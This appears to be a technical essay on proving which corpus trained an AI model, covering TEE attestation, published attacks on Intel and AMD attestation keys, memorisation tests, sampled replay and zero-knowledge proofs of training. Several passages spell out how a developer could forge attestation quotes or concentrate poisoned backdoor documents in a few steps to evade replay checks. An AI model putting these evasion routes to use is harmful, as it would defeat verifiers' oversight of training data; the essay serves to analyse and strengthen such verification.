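Here a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. For example, let L be 3, a be 10 and p be 97, and let the text's token numbers be 4, 1, 7, 2. The first three tokens give 417, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 97. To get the next fingerprint, the program removes the 4 and adds the 2: (29 − 4 × 100) × 10 + 2 = −3,708, which is 75 modulo 97. Calculating 172 modulo 97 directly gives the same result. Each new token takes only a few operations, however long the window is.

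Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard stores the fingerprints in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can produce false matches but never misses a stored value. A "not found" result is therefore reliable for exact matches, which makes the filter suitable for exclusion claims.

An exact search can miss text that has been slightly edited. If the search looks for matching runs of 32 tokens, it won't find a 100-token exam question whose 25th, 50th and 75th tokens have been changed, because no unchanged run is longer than 25 tokens. A reader would still recognise the question immediately.

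A program can find such near-duplicates by splitting each text into short overlapping phrases, then dividing the number of phrases two texts share by the total number of distinct phrases in the pair. Two texts of 100 words that differ in one word near the middle typically share 91 of 101 five-word phrases, a similarity of 0.90. The searcher has to choose a cut-off, and lowering it catches more heavily edited copies but also flags more unrelated texts that use the same stock phrases. If the corpus is private, the developer can run the search program inside a TEE and publish the signed result.

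A paraphrase or a translation may share no phrases with the original. Software that compares meanings can find some of these, but its scores don't separate a reworded copy from an independent text on the same subject, so a developer can report at most that no record scored above the cut-off. Searching the corpus for a text also can't show that a model lacks a behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned chosen responses to specific prompts that never appeared in its training corpus.

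All these searches cover only the inputs that the searcher knows about. An exclusion claim therefore needs a closed list of inputs. The reviewed program must be unable to read anything else, and the search must cover each input and the data used to produce it. In the Llama example, a search of the 52,000 fine-tuning records can't show whether Meta's corpus contained the exam. The developer could honestly claim only that the fine-tuning set shares no run of 32 tokens with the exam.

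### Choosing the run and serving the model

A developer can attest ten training runs and publish only one. All the evidence is genuine, and training several versions is normal practice. The corpus claim is still true of the published run, but if the developer picked the run that did best on the test, its score overstates what the corpus usually produces. The choice also conveys a little information about the test, at most 10 bits for one run picked from 1,024. Registering each run in advance reveals the discarded runs, but not practice runs the developer did privately.

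The published file may also not be the model that people use. Most users reach large models through a website or an API and never receive the weights, so they can't hash them and compare the result with `h_release`. A provider could publish receipts for one model and answer questions with another. Laminator and PAL*M therefore define evidence for each individual answer. This evidence includes hashes of the question, the model and the answer. For conversations, PAL*M adds a hash of the earlier questions and answers.

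Producing this evidence slows small models considerably. In Laminator, obtaining a hardware quote took between 23 and 32 milliseconds per answer, and the total overhead ranged from about 40% to 3,955%. Duddu and colleagues reduced it by signing answers with a software key that a single quote had tied to the enclave. They report the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but it is 17% to 117% when calculated from their running times. For the image models, nearly all of the remaining overhead came from hashing the model again for every answer, which a server could do once when it loads the weights. A large language model often takes seconds to answer, so a signature that takes a few milliseconds would add little to the total time.

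Even with this evidence, an answer can contain text from outside the corpus. Providers commonly add hidden instructions to a user's question, and many services fetch web pages or documents and include them in the model's input. A model that never trained on a novel can quote it if the service fetches the text. Neither system's evidence has a separate field for such additions, so a reviewer has to check how the serving program assembles the model's input.

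### What a false claim leaves behind

Even with these gaps, attested training leaves a developer less room for evasion than a model card, which is usually the alternative. In a model card, a developer can write "trained only on licensed text" and later explain that the sentence didn't refer to fine-tuning. With attested training, a developer who wants to use D5 secretly has to put it in the published corpus, in another declared input or in the program, or else obtain weights or answers from a model that has already learned it. If the developer follows the rule about inputs, the evidence contains a hash for each of these files.

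Suppose, two years after release, the model in the running example recites a paragraph found only in D5. An investigator asks for the corpus, the instruction set and the source code of the training image. The developer can't hand over cleaned versions, because their hashes wouldn't match the receipts. If the paragraph is in the instruction set, the investigator knows which file contained it, which step used that file and who certified its contents. If the paragraph isn't in any of the files, the investigator can examine the teacher model, the program's code and the hardware.

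The investigation is possible only if somebody kept the files. If the developer has deleted the instruction set, an investigator can use `h_instr` to check a surviving copy, but not to recover the contents. A customer or regulator that wants to rely on the receipts should therefore require the developer to store every input for as long as the model remains in use.

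## When the hardware itself cannot be trusted

The thirteen checks depend on a valid quote coming from a genuine TEE running the program it has measured. Since September 2025, researchers have broken this assumption on several generations of Intel and AMD server processors. Many of their attacks require opening the server, which a developer that trains in its own data centre can do.

### When the machine's owner is the suspect

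Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly for cloud computing. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it and the customer controls the data. The customer distrusts the provider's software but still benefits from the provider's locks and guards. In attested training, the developer may both run the chip and control the data. The verifier needs the chip's protection but has no access to the building, where the developer can work on the hardware in private for as long as it likes.

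Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, even swapping one GPU for another, although their adversary controls the host machine. Their assumptions suit a developer that rents its machines better than one that owns them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that Intel and AMD also put physical attacks out of scope. Wombatech (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, says the same of NVIDIA. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

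*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, distinguishes custody (who holds the machine and whether anyone has tampered with it) from isolation and measurement, which chip makers provide. A standard TDX quote contains nothing about custody, so a quote from an attacker's garage looks the same as one from a guarded data centre.

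### Attacks published since September 2025

WireTap extracted a key that signs quotes from an Intel SGX machine with fully trusted status, according to SecurityWeek. Battering RAM, from the same period, gives an attacker access to protected memory. The equipment for these two attacks costs $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025).

The TEE.fail attack followed on 28 October 2025. Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor's own certification key from an Intel TDX machine with the status "UpToDate", which let them sign any SGX or TDX quote on any computer. Their equipment cost under $1,000. They also extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. They claim to have extracted attestation keys only from Intel, although Unmitigated Risk, a practitioner's blog, lists AMD attestation keys among the results too. They passed NVIDIA's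 attestation while running GPU work without any TEE protection, by presenting genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer as their own. They didn't extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

Three attacks from 2026 need no physical access. StackWarp lets a malicious host disturb the computation inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. Fabricked gives the host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports, with a success rate of 100% according to Tom's Hardware. In May, Shen and Qin (2026) used an attack they call BadFuse to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*).

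| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | server hardware | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon | out of scope |
| Battering RAM | server hardware | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP | out of scope |
| TEE.fail | server hardware | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | out of scope |
| StackWarp | host software | AMD SEV-SNP | updates issued |
| Fabricked | host software | AMD SEV-SNP | updates issued |
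| BadFuse | host software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | no action thought necessary |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms the affected Xeon generations and doesn't change the company's earlier position. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, and AMD gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a report from several of the researchers behind Battering RAM. But in December 2025 AMD did issue updates for another physical attack, which could run an attacker's code on its security processor, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* classes that attack as out of scope too.

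AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists mitigations for StackWarp. One of the researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also advises operators to switch off hyperthreading temporarily for virtual machines with high integrity requirements. A training run done solely to prove its own integrity has such requirements.

AMD's answer to BadFuse is the least convincing. Its processors derive signing keys from a chain of hashes, which in simplified form is:

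`s_(i−1) = H(s_i)`

The chain starts from a root seed, s_255, and firmware with security version v receives a key based on s_v. An attacker who breaks version 10 can calculate s_9 but not s_11, because the hash can't be reversed. An old flaw should therefore never let anyone sign as newer firmware. Shen and Qin obtained the root seed, which lets them calculate the key for every version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack requires first exploiting a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD introduced version-specific keys to contain flaws in old firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so their result doesn't show that later generations have the same weakness.

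The falling price of physical attacks matters less here than in most discussions of TEEs, because the potential attacker is the model's developer. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for comparable equipment. That price would deter a hobbyist, but even Open-1B's small training run would cost about $96,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, and developers of large models spend far more.

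### What an extracted key allows

Suppose the developer in the running example has trained on the undeclared shard D5 and holds a certification key extracted from one Intel server. It can then produce evidence for an honest run that never happened:

1. It trains on D1 to D5 on ordinary machines and hashes the resulting weights to get `h_base`.
2. It calculates `h_corpus` and `m_tokens` from the published shards, as the approved program would have done.
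3. It writes a quote with the approved program's launch measurement and register values, and with report data calculated from the hashes above.
4. It signs the quote with a key that traces back to Intel's root certificate.

A verifier can't distinguish a forged quote from a real one, because both carry a valid signature over the expected values. The signature and firmware checks pass because the processor's certificate is genuine and Intel hasn't revoked it. The launch measurement matches because the developer copied it from the reviewers' list. Reading the source code doesn't help, since that code never ran. The developer can also use a GPU token from another machine. Although a real forger would choose sensible measurements, Chuang and colleagues made a TDX quote with nonsensical ones that still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the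 state of permissionless TEEs*.

The developer needs to break only one machine, which could be a second-hand server that has never trained anything. The developer can also choose which corpus to claim after the model is finished. Dating the run offers partial protection, because the receipt's entry in a log still shows the latest date the receipt could have been made. But the developer can use an old public timestamp as the challenge to make the run appear to have started months earlier.

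A forged quote can also expose the verifier's secrets. An auditor may encrypt private test questions for a key in the quote, as in the evaluation design of Schnabl and colleagues. A developer who forged the quote can then decrypt the questions and train on them before the evaluation.

### Leaks of secrets and the case for exclaves

Many published attacks on TEEs reveal data without forging evidence or changing a calculation. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses research that traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. For a hospital renting a server, such a leak could expose patients' records. A developer training on its own machines would learn little from it, because it already has the corpus and the weights. The leak doesn't undermine the claim about the corpus unless it includes a signing key.

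Guo and colleagues build VerifiableFL on this difference. They argue that ordinary TEEs unnecessarily make integrity depend on secrecy. In SGX, for example, the key that signs quotes is held in an enclave's memory, so a leak from that memory lets an attacker forge quotes. Their alternative, the exclave, protects a program and its data from changes but lets the machine's owner read both. The only remaining secret is the attestation key, which a separate security processor stores and never exposes to software.

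A developer can apply part of this idea today by requesting a hardware signature for every receipt. The program then doesn't need its own signing key, which is the kind of secret that exclaves avoid. Guo and colleagues measured less than seven milliseconds to obtain a signature from AMD's security processor. But AMD's current design keeps another secret in the virtual machine, a key that protects the machine's messages to the security processor. Removing that key would take the firmware changes that Guo and colleagues couldn't make.

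Exclaves also fail if an attacker extracts the attestation key. Guo and colleagues exclude advanced physical attacks on the security processor because of their cost and the expertise they require. Shen and Qin have since obtained the root seed on Milan with software alone, and Guo and colleagues ran their CPU-only experiments on processors from that generation. An exclave wouldn't withstand an attacker who can write to protected memory either, since it relies on the same isolation as other TEEs. The design prevents a large class of leaks, but it doesn't solve the problem of a hostile owner.

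### Keeping the hardware out of the developer's hands

The most practical remedy is for someone other than the developer to host the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, so the host must keep the developer's staff away from the hardware. The 2026 attacks on AMD require control of the host software and firmware, which a developer renting a virtual machine doesn't have. The host must be independent, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all run large clouds, also develop AI models or invest in companies that do.

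The verifier then needs proof that the run took place at the host's site. According to the same essay, Google adds no signature of its own to TDX quotes from ordinary confidential virtual machines, and anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get a similar-looking quote. Microsoft Azure adds a certificate chain that identifies its cloud. Amazon signs Nitro attestations itself, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so the verifier has to trust Amazon completely.

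Intel's planned Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The specification exists, but according to the essay, the software hasn't shipped and nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD. Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, sends people to confirm where specific machines are. It has no searchable public register yet, and inspecting each processor in person doesn't scale well.

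Chuang and colleagues also suggest a list of approved processors. This would block the forgery described above, because the extracted key's certificate belongs to one processor, and a second-hand server wouldn't be on the list. The list fails if someone extracted a key before the host received the machine. To help prevent this, the host should reset each processor to its factory state before endorsing it. Intel's endorsement scheme then gives the processor a new identifier, and earlier endorsements no longer apply.

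A developer that insists on using its own data centre could put the servers in tamper-evident housings. An inspector would seal them before the run and examine the seals afterwards. Servers break down, so during a four-week run the inspector would also have to attend every repair. The seals protect only the machines they cover, so the verifier must still reject quotes from all other processors. The seals also do not prevent attacks through host software.

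### Revoking keys and combining vendors

When researchers disclose an ordinary flaw in SGX, Intel typically releases new microcode, and affected machines must install it to regain trusted status, as SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains. No such update exists for TEE.fail. Intel could revoke the key of a machine it knows an attacker has broken, but a developer who extracts a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone.

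A flaw reported to the vendor stays hidden from most verifiers for a while. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May, 126 days later. A verifier who checked a Milan receipt in March would have found nothing wrong. After public disclosure, a verifier can reject old firmware on most processors, but this doesn't help on Milan because someone with the root seed can sign as the newest version. The cautious policy is to reject every Milan quote unless independent evidence shows who had custody of the machine.

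Combining evidence from two vendors' hardware does not always force a developer to break both. PAL*M combines Intel and NVIDIA evidence, but TEE.fail shows that once the Intel quote is false, nothing reliable connects the GPU token to the run. Repeating the whole run on an Intel machine and an AMD machine would give more independent evidence, but it would double the cost and require training that gives identical weights on different hardware, which few developers have achieved. The same equipment also worked against both Intel and AMD in TEE.fail, so a developer that can break one may well be able to break the other.

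Duplication makes more sense for tokenising and hashing, which take little compute and should give the same result on any processor. For a private corpus, two hosts with different hardware could each calculate `h_tokens` and `m_tokens`. If either host is honest, a false result from the other will show up as a mismatch. But each host needs access to the corpus, so every additional host makes a leak more likely.

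### What happens to old receipts

A receipt's signature still verifies after somebody breaks the platform that produced it, but more people could now have forged it. Suppose the developer produced R3 on a 5th Gen Xeon and entered it in a transparency log on 1 June 2025. A forger would have needed to discover an attack like TEE.fail nearly five months before TEE.fail was published. A forger could have used the published attack to produce a receipt logged in December 2025, so the verifier should ask for evidence of custody before relying on one. The verifier should judge a receipt's age by the log's date rather than any date in the receipt itself.

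A receipt logged before a flaw was disclosed is weaker evidence when the developer is well funded, because the flaw was in the hardware from the beginning and the developer may have found it first. Shen and Qin cite a physical attack from 2021 that could extract signing seeds from AMD processors up to and including Milan's generation. A Milan receipt from 2023 therefore predates BadFuse, but by then an owner willing to open the machine already had a public method of extracting the seeds.

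Nobody can sign such a receipt again, but the verifier can still use much of the chain. The corpus hash, the links between receipts and the log dates don't depend on the TEE. The developer can repeat the tokenising, evaluation and quantisation on sound hardware and compare the outputs, provided those steps are deterministic. This usually leaves only the training and fine-tuning receipts, R3 and R4, unsupported. A developer that kept the data and the checkpoints can then use methods that need no trusted hardware.

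When the platform fails, the auditor should also notify anyone relying on results it has already issued, such as a hospital that bought the model because of a signed audit result. An expiry date on the result would make the hospital ask again even if the auditor forgot to notify it.

### Trusting the chip maker and its government

All these remedies assume that the chip maker is honest. Whoever controls Intel's root signing key can certify a processor that doesn't exist and sign quotes in its name, without breaking any hardware. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a foreign government that accepts attested evidence from an American developer must trust that neither these companies nor the US government will help the developer lie.

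*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root key material for every processor they ship, and that a US national security letter could force them to hand it over in secret. The US government issued over 11,000 of these letters in 2023. They cover only certain kinds of records, so a demand for signing keys would probably need another legal basis. The essay argues that spying on a confidential workload would require both the chip maker's keys and the cloud operator's cooperation. Forging evidence of a training run is easier because it requires only the signing key.

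Commercial interest offers some reassurance. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that a cloud company has no business reason to order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could ruin it. The same argument applies to a chip maker issuing false certificates, but it is weaker when a government gives the order and forbids anyone to mention it.

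A foreign developer that trains honestly on Intel hardware also depends on Intel, because it needs Intel's certificates to prove that it did so. Intel could revoke them or stop issuing them, for instance under sanctions. Open hardware that any country could inspect and manufacture would reduce this dependence. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on such a design, but the signing chip alone is a four-year programme.

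## Checking the claim without relying on trusted hardware

If researchers break the security of the platform that produced a training receipt, the developer needs other evidence that the weights came from the published corpus. So does a government that doesn't trust foreign chip makers. A verifier can test saved checkpoints for signs of what the model learned, have a sample of the training steps replayed, or ask for a mathematical proof of the calculation. Each method replaces trust in the chip with another assumption, and the ones that need less computation detect large changes to a corpus much better than small ones.

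### Testing what the model has learned

In 2023, Choi and colleagues defined proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. With high probability, the verifier must accept an honest developer and reject any false dataset that an attacker could feasibly construct. The older proof-of-learning only had to withstand attackers who used less computing power than the original training run. A developer hiding part of its corpus might well use more, so the newer definition drops that limit.

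They don't claim to have a protocol that provably meets this definition. In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The committed random seed described earlier fixes the starting weights and data order, so the developer can't choose them to suit a finished model. The verifier then must check whether training on the declared data produced the checkpoints.

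The most direct test is to load one checkpoint, train on the data listed for the next stretch, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two may differ slightly even if the trainer was honest, so the verifier divides the difference by the distance the weights moved during the stretch. If the weights moved 10 units and the repetition ends 0.2 units from the next checkpoint, the ratio is 2%. The verifier sets a limit on this ratio in advance. Repeating every stretch would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier can test only a few.

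For the other stretches, Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training. A model temporarily overfits to text it has just read, meaning that it predicts this text better than similar text it has never seen. The advantage fades as training continues. For a record d and checkpoint W, they measure it as:

`M(d, W) = average loss on unseen records − loss on d`

The loss is the model's prediction error. Suppose the average loss on unseen records stays at 3.20, while the loss on records from shard D3 falls from 3.19 to 3.05 when the model reads the shard. M then rises from 0.01 to 0.15. If the developer had skipped D3, M would have stayed close to 0.01. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of openly released models, M was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model read the data. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with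 70 million.

The verifier can also estimate how much of a shard the developer could have left out. It calculates the rise in M for a sample of unseen records and finds the value that 10% of them fall below. If only 2% of the records from D3 fall below that value, the developer can have skipped at most about a fifth of the shard, because skipping a fifth would by itself put 2% of the records below it. These tests need few records, and Choi and colleagues put the extra compute at as little as 1.3% of the original run.

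The tests are poor at detecting added data because they examine only the declared records. If the developer mixes the undeclared shard D5 into the batches that contain D3, the model still learns D3 and M still rises at the right time. The verifier can't measure M for D5 without its text. Retraining that stretch of the run might reveal the addition, but only if the verifier happens to choose that stretch and D5 moved the weights by more than the permitted difference. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient method will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few records. Liu and Sharma found that the memorisation test didn't reliably detect added sequences. This gap is serious because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

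The tests work on old runs if the developer kept the data and checkpoints. But if the developer never committed to a seed, the verifier has much less protection against an invented training history. The verifier also needs to see the corpus, code and weights, so for most commercial models only an auditor the developer trusts can run the tests.

### Recording every step and replaying a few

Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that runs beside the training program on the developer's own machines. The system writes a signed record of every step, called a tape, and replays about 1% of the steps during the run. Each replay uses the same hardware as the original step, so it should give identical numbers. This avoids the rounding differences that make later retraining hard to judge.

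The tape begins with a nonce, the hashes of the starting weights and of the update function, and the first public key. The update function is the compiled program that carries out one training step. PyTorch and JAX, another training library, can both export it in a self-contained form, which prevents it from picking up extra data from elsewhere on the machine. For each step, the recording program then works as follows:

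1. It hashes the batch of data, the weights and the optimiser's internal state before the step.
2. After the training program has carried out the step, it hashes the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It derives a random number between 0 and 1 from these hashes, the previous entry and a secret. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the update function on the declared batch and compares the results.
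5. It signs the entry, discards the signing key and derives a new one for the next entry.

The recording program chooses which steps to replay after the results can no longer be changed, so the trainer can't limit its cheating to steps that won't be checked.

Each batch gets the token fingerprints described earlier and an ordinary hash that ties it to its step. A developer that uses D5 can therefore get caught in two ways. If it puts D5 in the declared batches, the tape will contain fingerprints that don't occur in the published corpus. If it trains on D5 without declaring it, the weights will differ from those the update function produces, and a replay will expose the difference.

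Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long, so Liu and Sharma first compress them into a parameter sketch. They multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hash the smaller result. For example, suppose one row has the weights 3, 6 and 3, and the sketch multiplies them by 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3 and adds the results:

- **Original weights 3, 6, 3:** 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
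- **One weight changed, giving 6, 6, 3:** 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the hash changes.
- **Two weights changed to compensate, giving 4, 4, 3:** 8/3 + 4/3 + 2 = 6, so the hash stays the same.

If the sketch keeps l numbers for each row, an attacker who alters a row must change at least l + 1 of its weights to leave the sketch unchanged. A check of individual weights is more likely to find a change spread over more weights.

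### What replaying 1% of the steps can catch

If a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99^k.

| False steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

The attacker chooses how many steps to falsify. If it spreads the 250 poisoned documents from the backdoor experiments over 250 steps, the chance of detection is 92%. But the documents contain only about 420,000 tokens, and Open-1B's training run used nearly five million per step, so they would all fit in one step, where the chance of detection is 1%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of added, removed and substituted data at the amounts that earlier studies found harmful, but they distributed the altered data evenly through the run. Concentrating the poisoned documents might make them less effective at planting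 a backdoor, though a verifier shouldn't count on that.

The same arithmetic undermines their claim that a 1% replay rate would force a cheat to train about 100 times, on average, to get a tape that passes. That is true only if about 458 steps are false. With 100 false steps, the average is fewer than three attempts. The rule that an abandoned run counts as a failure therefore matters more than they suggest.

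Their theorem is also much weaker than the simple formula. For each false step, it limits the chance of escaping detection to the larger of two values, leaving out a negligible term for the chance of breaking the cryptography:

`max(1 − p × g / N, 1 − p)`

Here p is the replay rate, N is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights an attacker can change without altering the sketch. For k false steps, the theorem raises this value to the power k.

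The second value is 0.99, as in the simple formula. It applies when a false step changes the optimiser's state, because a replay compares that state in full. Training on undeclared text with a common optimiser such as AdamW would normally change it. The first value applies when an attacker edits only the weights and hides the edit from the sketch. The replay then compares just one randomly chosen weight. With 100 million weights and a g of 101, chosen here for illustration, the guaranteed chance of catching such a step is about one in 100 million. Because the theorem must cover this attack, it guarantees a detection rate of only 0.0003% for 300 false steps, compared with 95% from the simple formula.

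The evidence that comparing sketches protects against hidden edits is therefore experimental. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million parameters and tried to change its output on chosen sequences while preserving the sketch and its behaviour on training text. The sketch comparison still detected every altered model they report. This is encouraging, but it covers one kind of attack on one small model.

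### The cost of recording and its weak point

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest model, which was split across two H100 GPUs, recording multiplied training time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11. The system saves memory by copying the optimiser's state to the host computer while the GPU works, and by subtracting the latest update to recover the earlier weights. The measurements cover 100 million tokens of training, so they show the overhead of recording but not whether the system can last through a run of several weeks. A verifier can check the tape as it arrives, using one ordinary processor core.

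The weak point is the recording program, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma distribute its critical part as an obfuscated virtual machine, a program scrambled to hide its keys and its workings. They assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code or alter it without spoiling the tape. A trainer that recovered the keys could sign a tape for a run that never happened, as it could with a key extracted from an Intel processor, but it wouldn't need to open a server to get them.

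They call this an engineering assumption and say they haven't had a full professional security audit. Their only test was to give the compiled package to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and ask it to forge a convincing tape. The agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence about the attacker that matters most, a developer with a valuable model to protect, who could employ specialists for months.

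The protocol doesn't require this assumption. In their formal proofs, Liu and Sharma replace the obfuscated program with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that it ran a given program correctly. They don't use one in practice because it would be slower.

### Proving the calculation itself

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, a developer can show that it carried out the declared calculation without disclosing the corpus or the weights. In the running example, it would prove this statement:

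*There are a corpus with root `h_corpus`, starting weights with hash `h_0` and final weights with hash `h_base`, and the declared program produces those final weights from that corpus and those starting weights.*

The developer needs the corpus, the weights and all the intermediate results to construct the proof, but the verifier needs only the hashes, the description of the program and the proof to check it. The proof doesn't depend on the developer's hardware, so extracting an attestation key doesn't help a developer cheat. The verifier relies on the security of the hash function and proof system, and on the software that translates the training program into equations. If the proof covers every step, even one undeclared document at any step makes the equations fail, whereas replaying a sample of steps could miss it.

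Proving a training run cryptographically takes a lot of computation. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the developer has to scale and round every fraction. With a scale of 16, the number 0.3 becomes 4.8, which rounds to 5. Squaring it gives 25, and dividing by 16 gives about 1.56, which rounds to 2. This converts back to 0.125, although 0.3 squared is 0.09. Real systems use much finer scales, but they still prove a slightly different calculation from the one that GPUs normally perform.

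*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviews the early systems. ZKML took about an hour to prove a single calculation by a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, took less than 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion. Both prove only the use of a finished model. To prove training, a system must also cover backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight. VeriLoRA did this for one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days. For full training, the paper cites an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

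Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that researchers are only beginning to build prototypes for proofs of training. One prototype, ZkAudit, could be especially useful for private corpora. The developer first proves that a committed dataset produced the committed weights. An auditor can later request a calculation on the dataset or the weights, such as how many records contain a particular passage, and receive a proof that the answer is correct.

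In 2025, Akgül and colleagues proposed a way to prove fine-tuning with less computation by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer. They report that proving one step on texts of 2,048 tokens takes between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in under 200 milliseconds. Their larger instruction dataset has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 batches of 64, so proving one pass through it step by step would take about 15 to 27 hours.

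The paper's method keeps the proofs manageable by approximating some functions and accepting any result within a stated tolerance. According to the paper, a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee by giving a dishonest developer room to adjust the weights. Tightening it increases the computation needed for the proof. The approximations also raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

### A blueprint for frontier training

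Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that developers could prove the pretraining of the largest models without such approximations. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training step. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The auditor's own devices, attached to the network cables, hash the data that passes between machines. Without these devices, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place.

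The auditor can later challenge any step. The developer then loads the saved weights, repeats the step and proves that a random selection of the results follows from the committed values. The proof would check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU performed, including its rounding.

For each result it checks, the auditor samples 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4,605, or about one in 10^20. Undeclared text in a batch would normally alter gradients throughout the model, so the sample should easily reveal it if the auditor challenges the step that used that batch. But challenging a full step would take a lot of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step of a 405-billion-parameter model requires 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, the basic equations of the proof. At the speed they assume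 for 1,024 GPUs, that would take about seven hours. An auditor can check selected parts of a step with much less computation, but can't fully challenge 1% of the steps in a long run. A developer that confined D5 to a few batches would therefore probably escape detection.

Much of the design exists only on paper:

| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Making training deterministic | 1.6–8.2% overhead reported on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs |
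| Hashing intermediate results | 1.6–3.3% overhead reported for one version, 0.5–1.5% estimated for a better one |
| Total overhead for the developer at 405 billion parameters | estimated at about 2–10% |
| Proving a complete training step | estimated from an assumed number of constraints |
| A working proof of concept | expected in about 36 months |

The overhead estimate also assumes a simple way of dividing the model among GPUs. Another common method, splitting individual layers, would add more overhead until someone writes new communication software for it. The network taps can't capture traffic between GPUs in the same machine. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

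Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of full backpropagation in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has demonstrated for a language model. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-2. If that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

Hardware faults are a different problem, because a GPU occasionally computes a wrong result without reporting an error. At the cited rates, a run of this size would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors, and any one of them could look like tampering. The auditor may fail an honest developer if it rejects every mismatch, but forgiving isolated mismatches lets a dishonest developer disguise a false step as a fault.

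### Which methods work well together

The table compares these methods with TEE attestation, using PAL*M as the example because it includes a GPU.

| Method | Main assumption | Overhead | Largest run shown | What the developer discloses | Catches added data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation (PAL*M) | the hardware is sound and someone has reviewed the program | up to about 6% for training, excluding the TEE itself | 124 million parameters from scratch, 8 billion in fine-tuning | hashes to everyone, code to a reviewer | yes, if the program measures every input |
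| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | attackers can't imitate normal learning | from 1.3% of training compute | 1 billion parameters | data, code and checkpoints to the verifier | not reliably |
| Sampled replay (Liu and Sharma) | nobody can forge the obfuscated program | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters, over a short stretch | token fingerprints, starting and final weights | usually, if spread over hundreds of steps |
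| Proof of fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | the proof system is secure and the tolerances are tight | 17–31 seconds per step | LoRA fine-tuning on up to 200,000 examples | hashes, settings and public starting weights | yes, within the tolerance |
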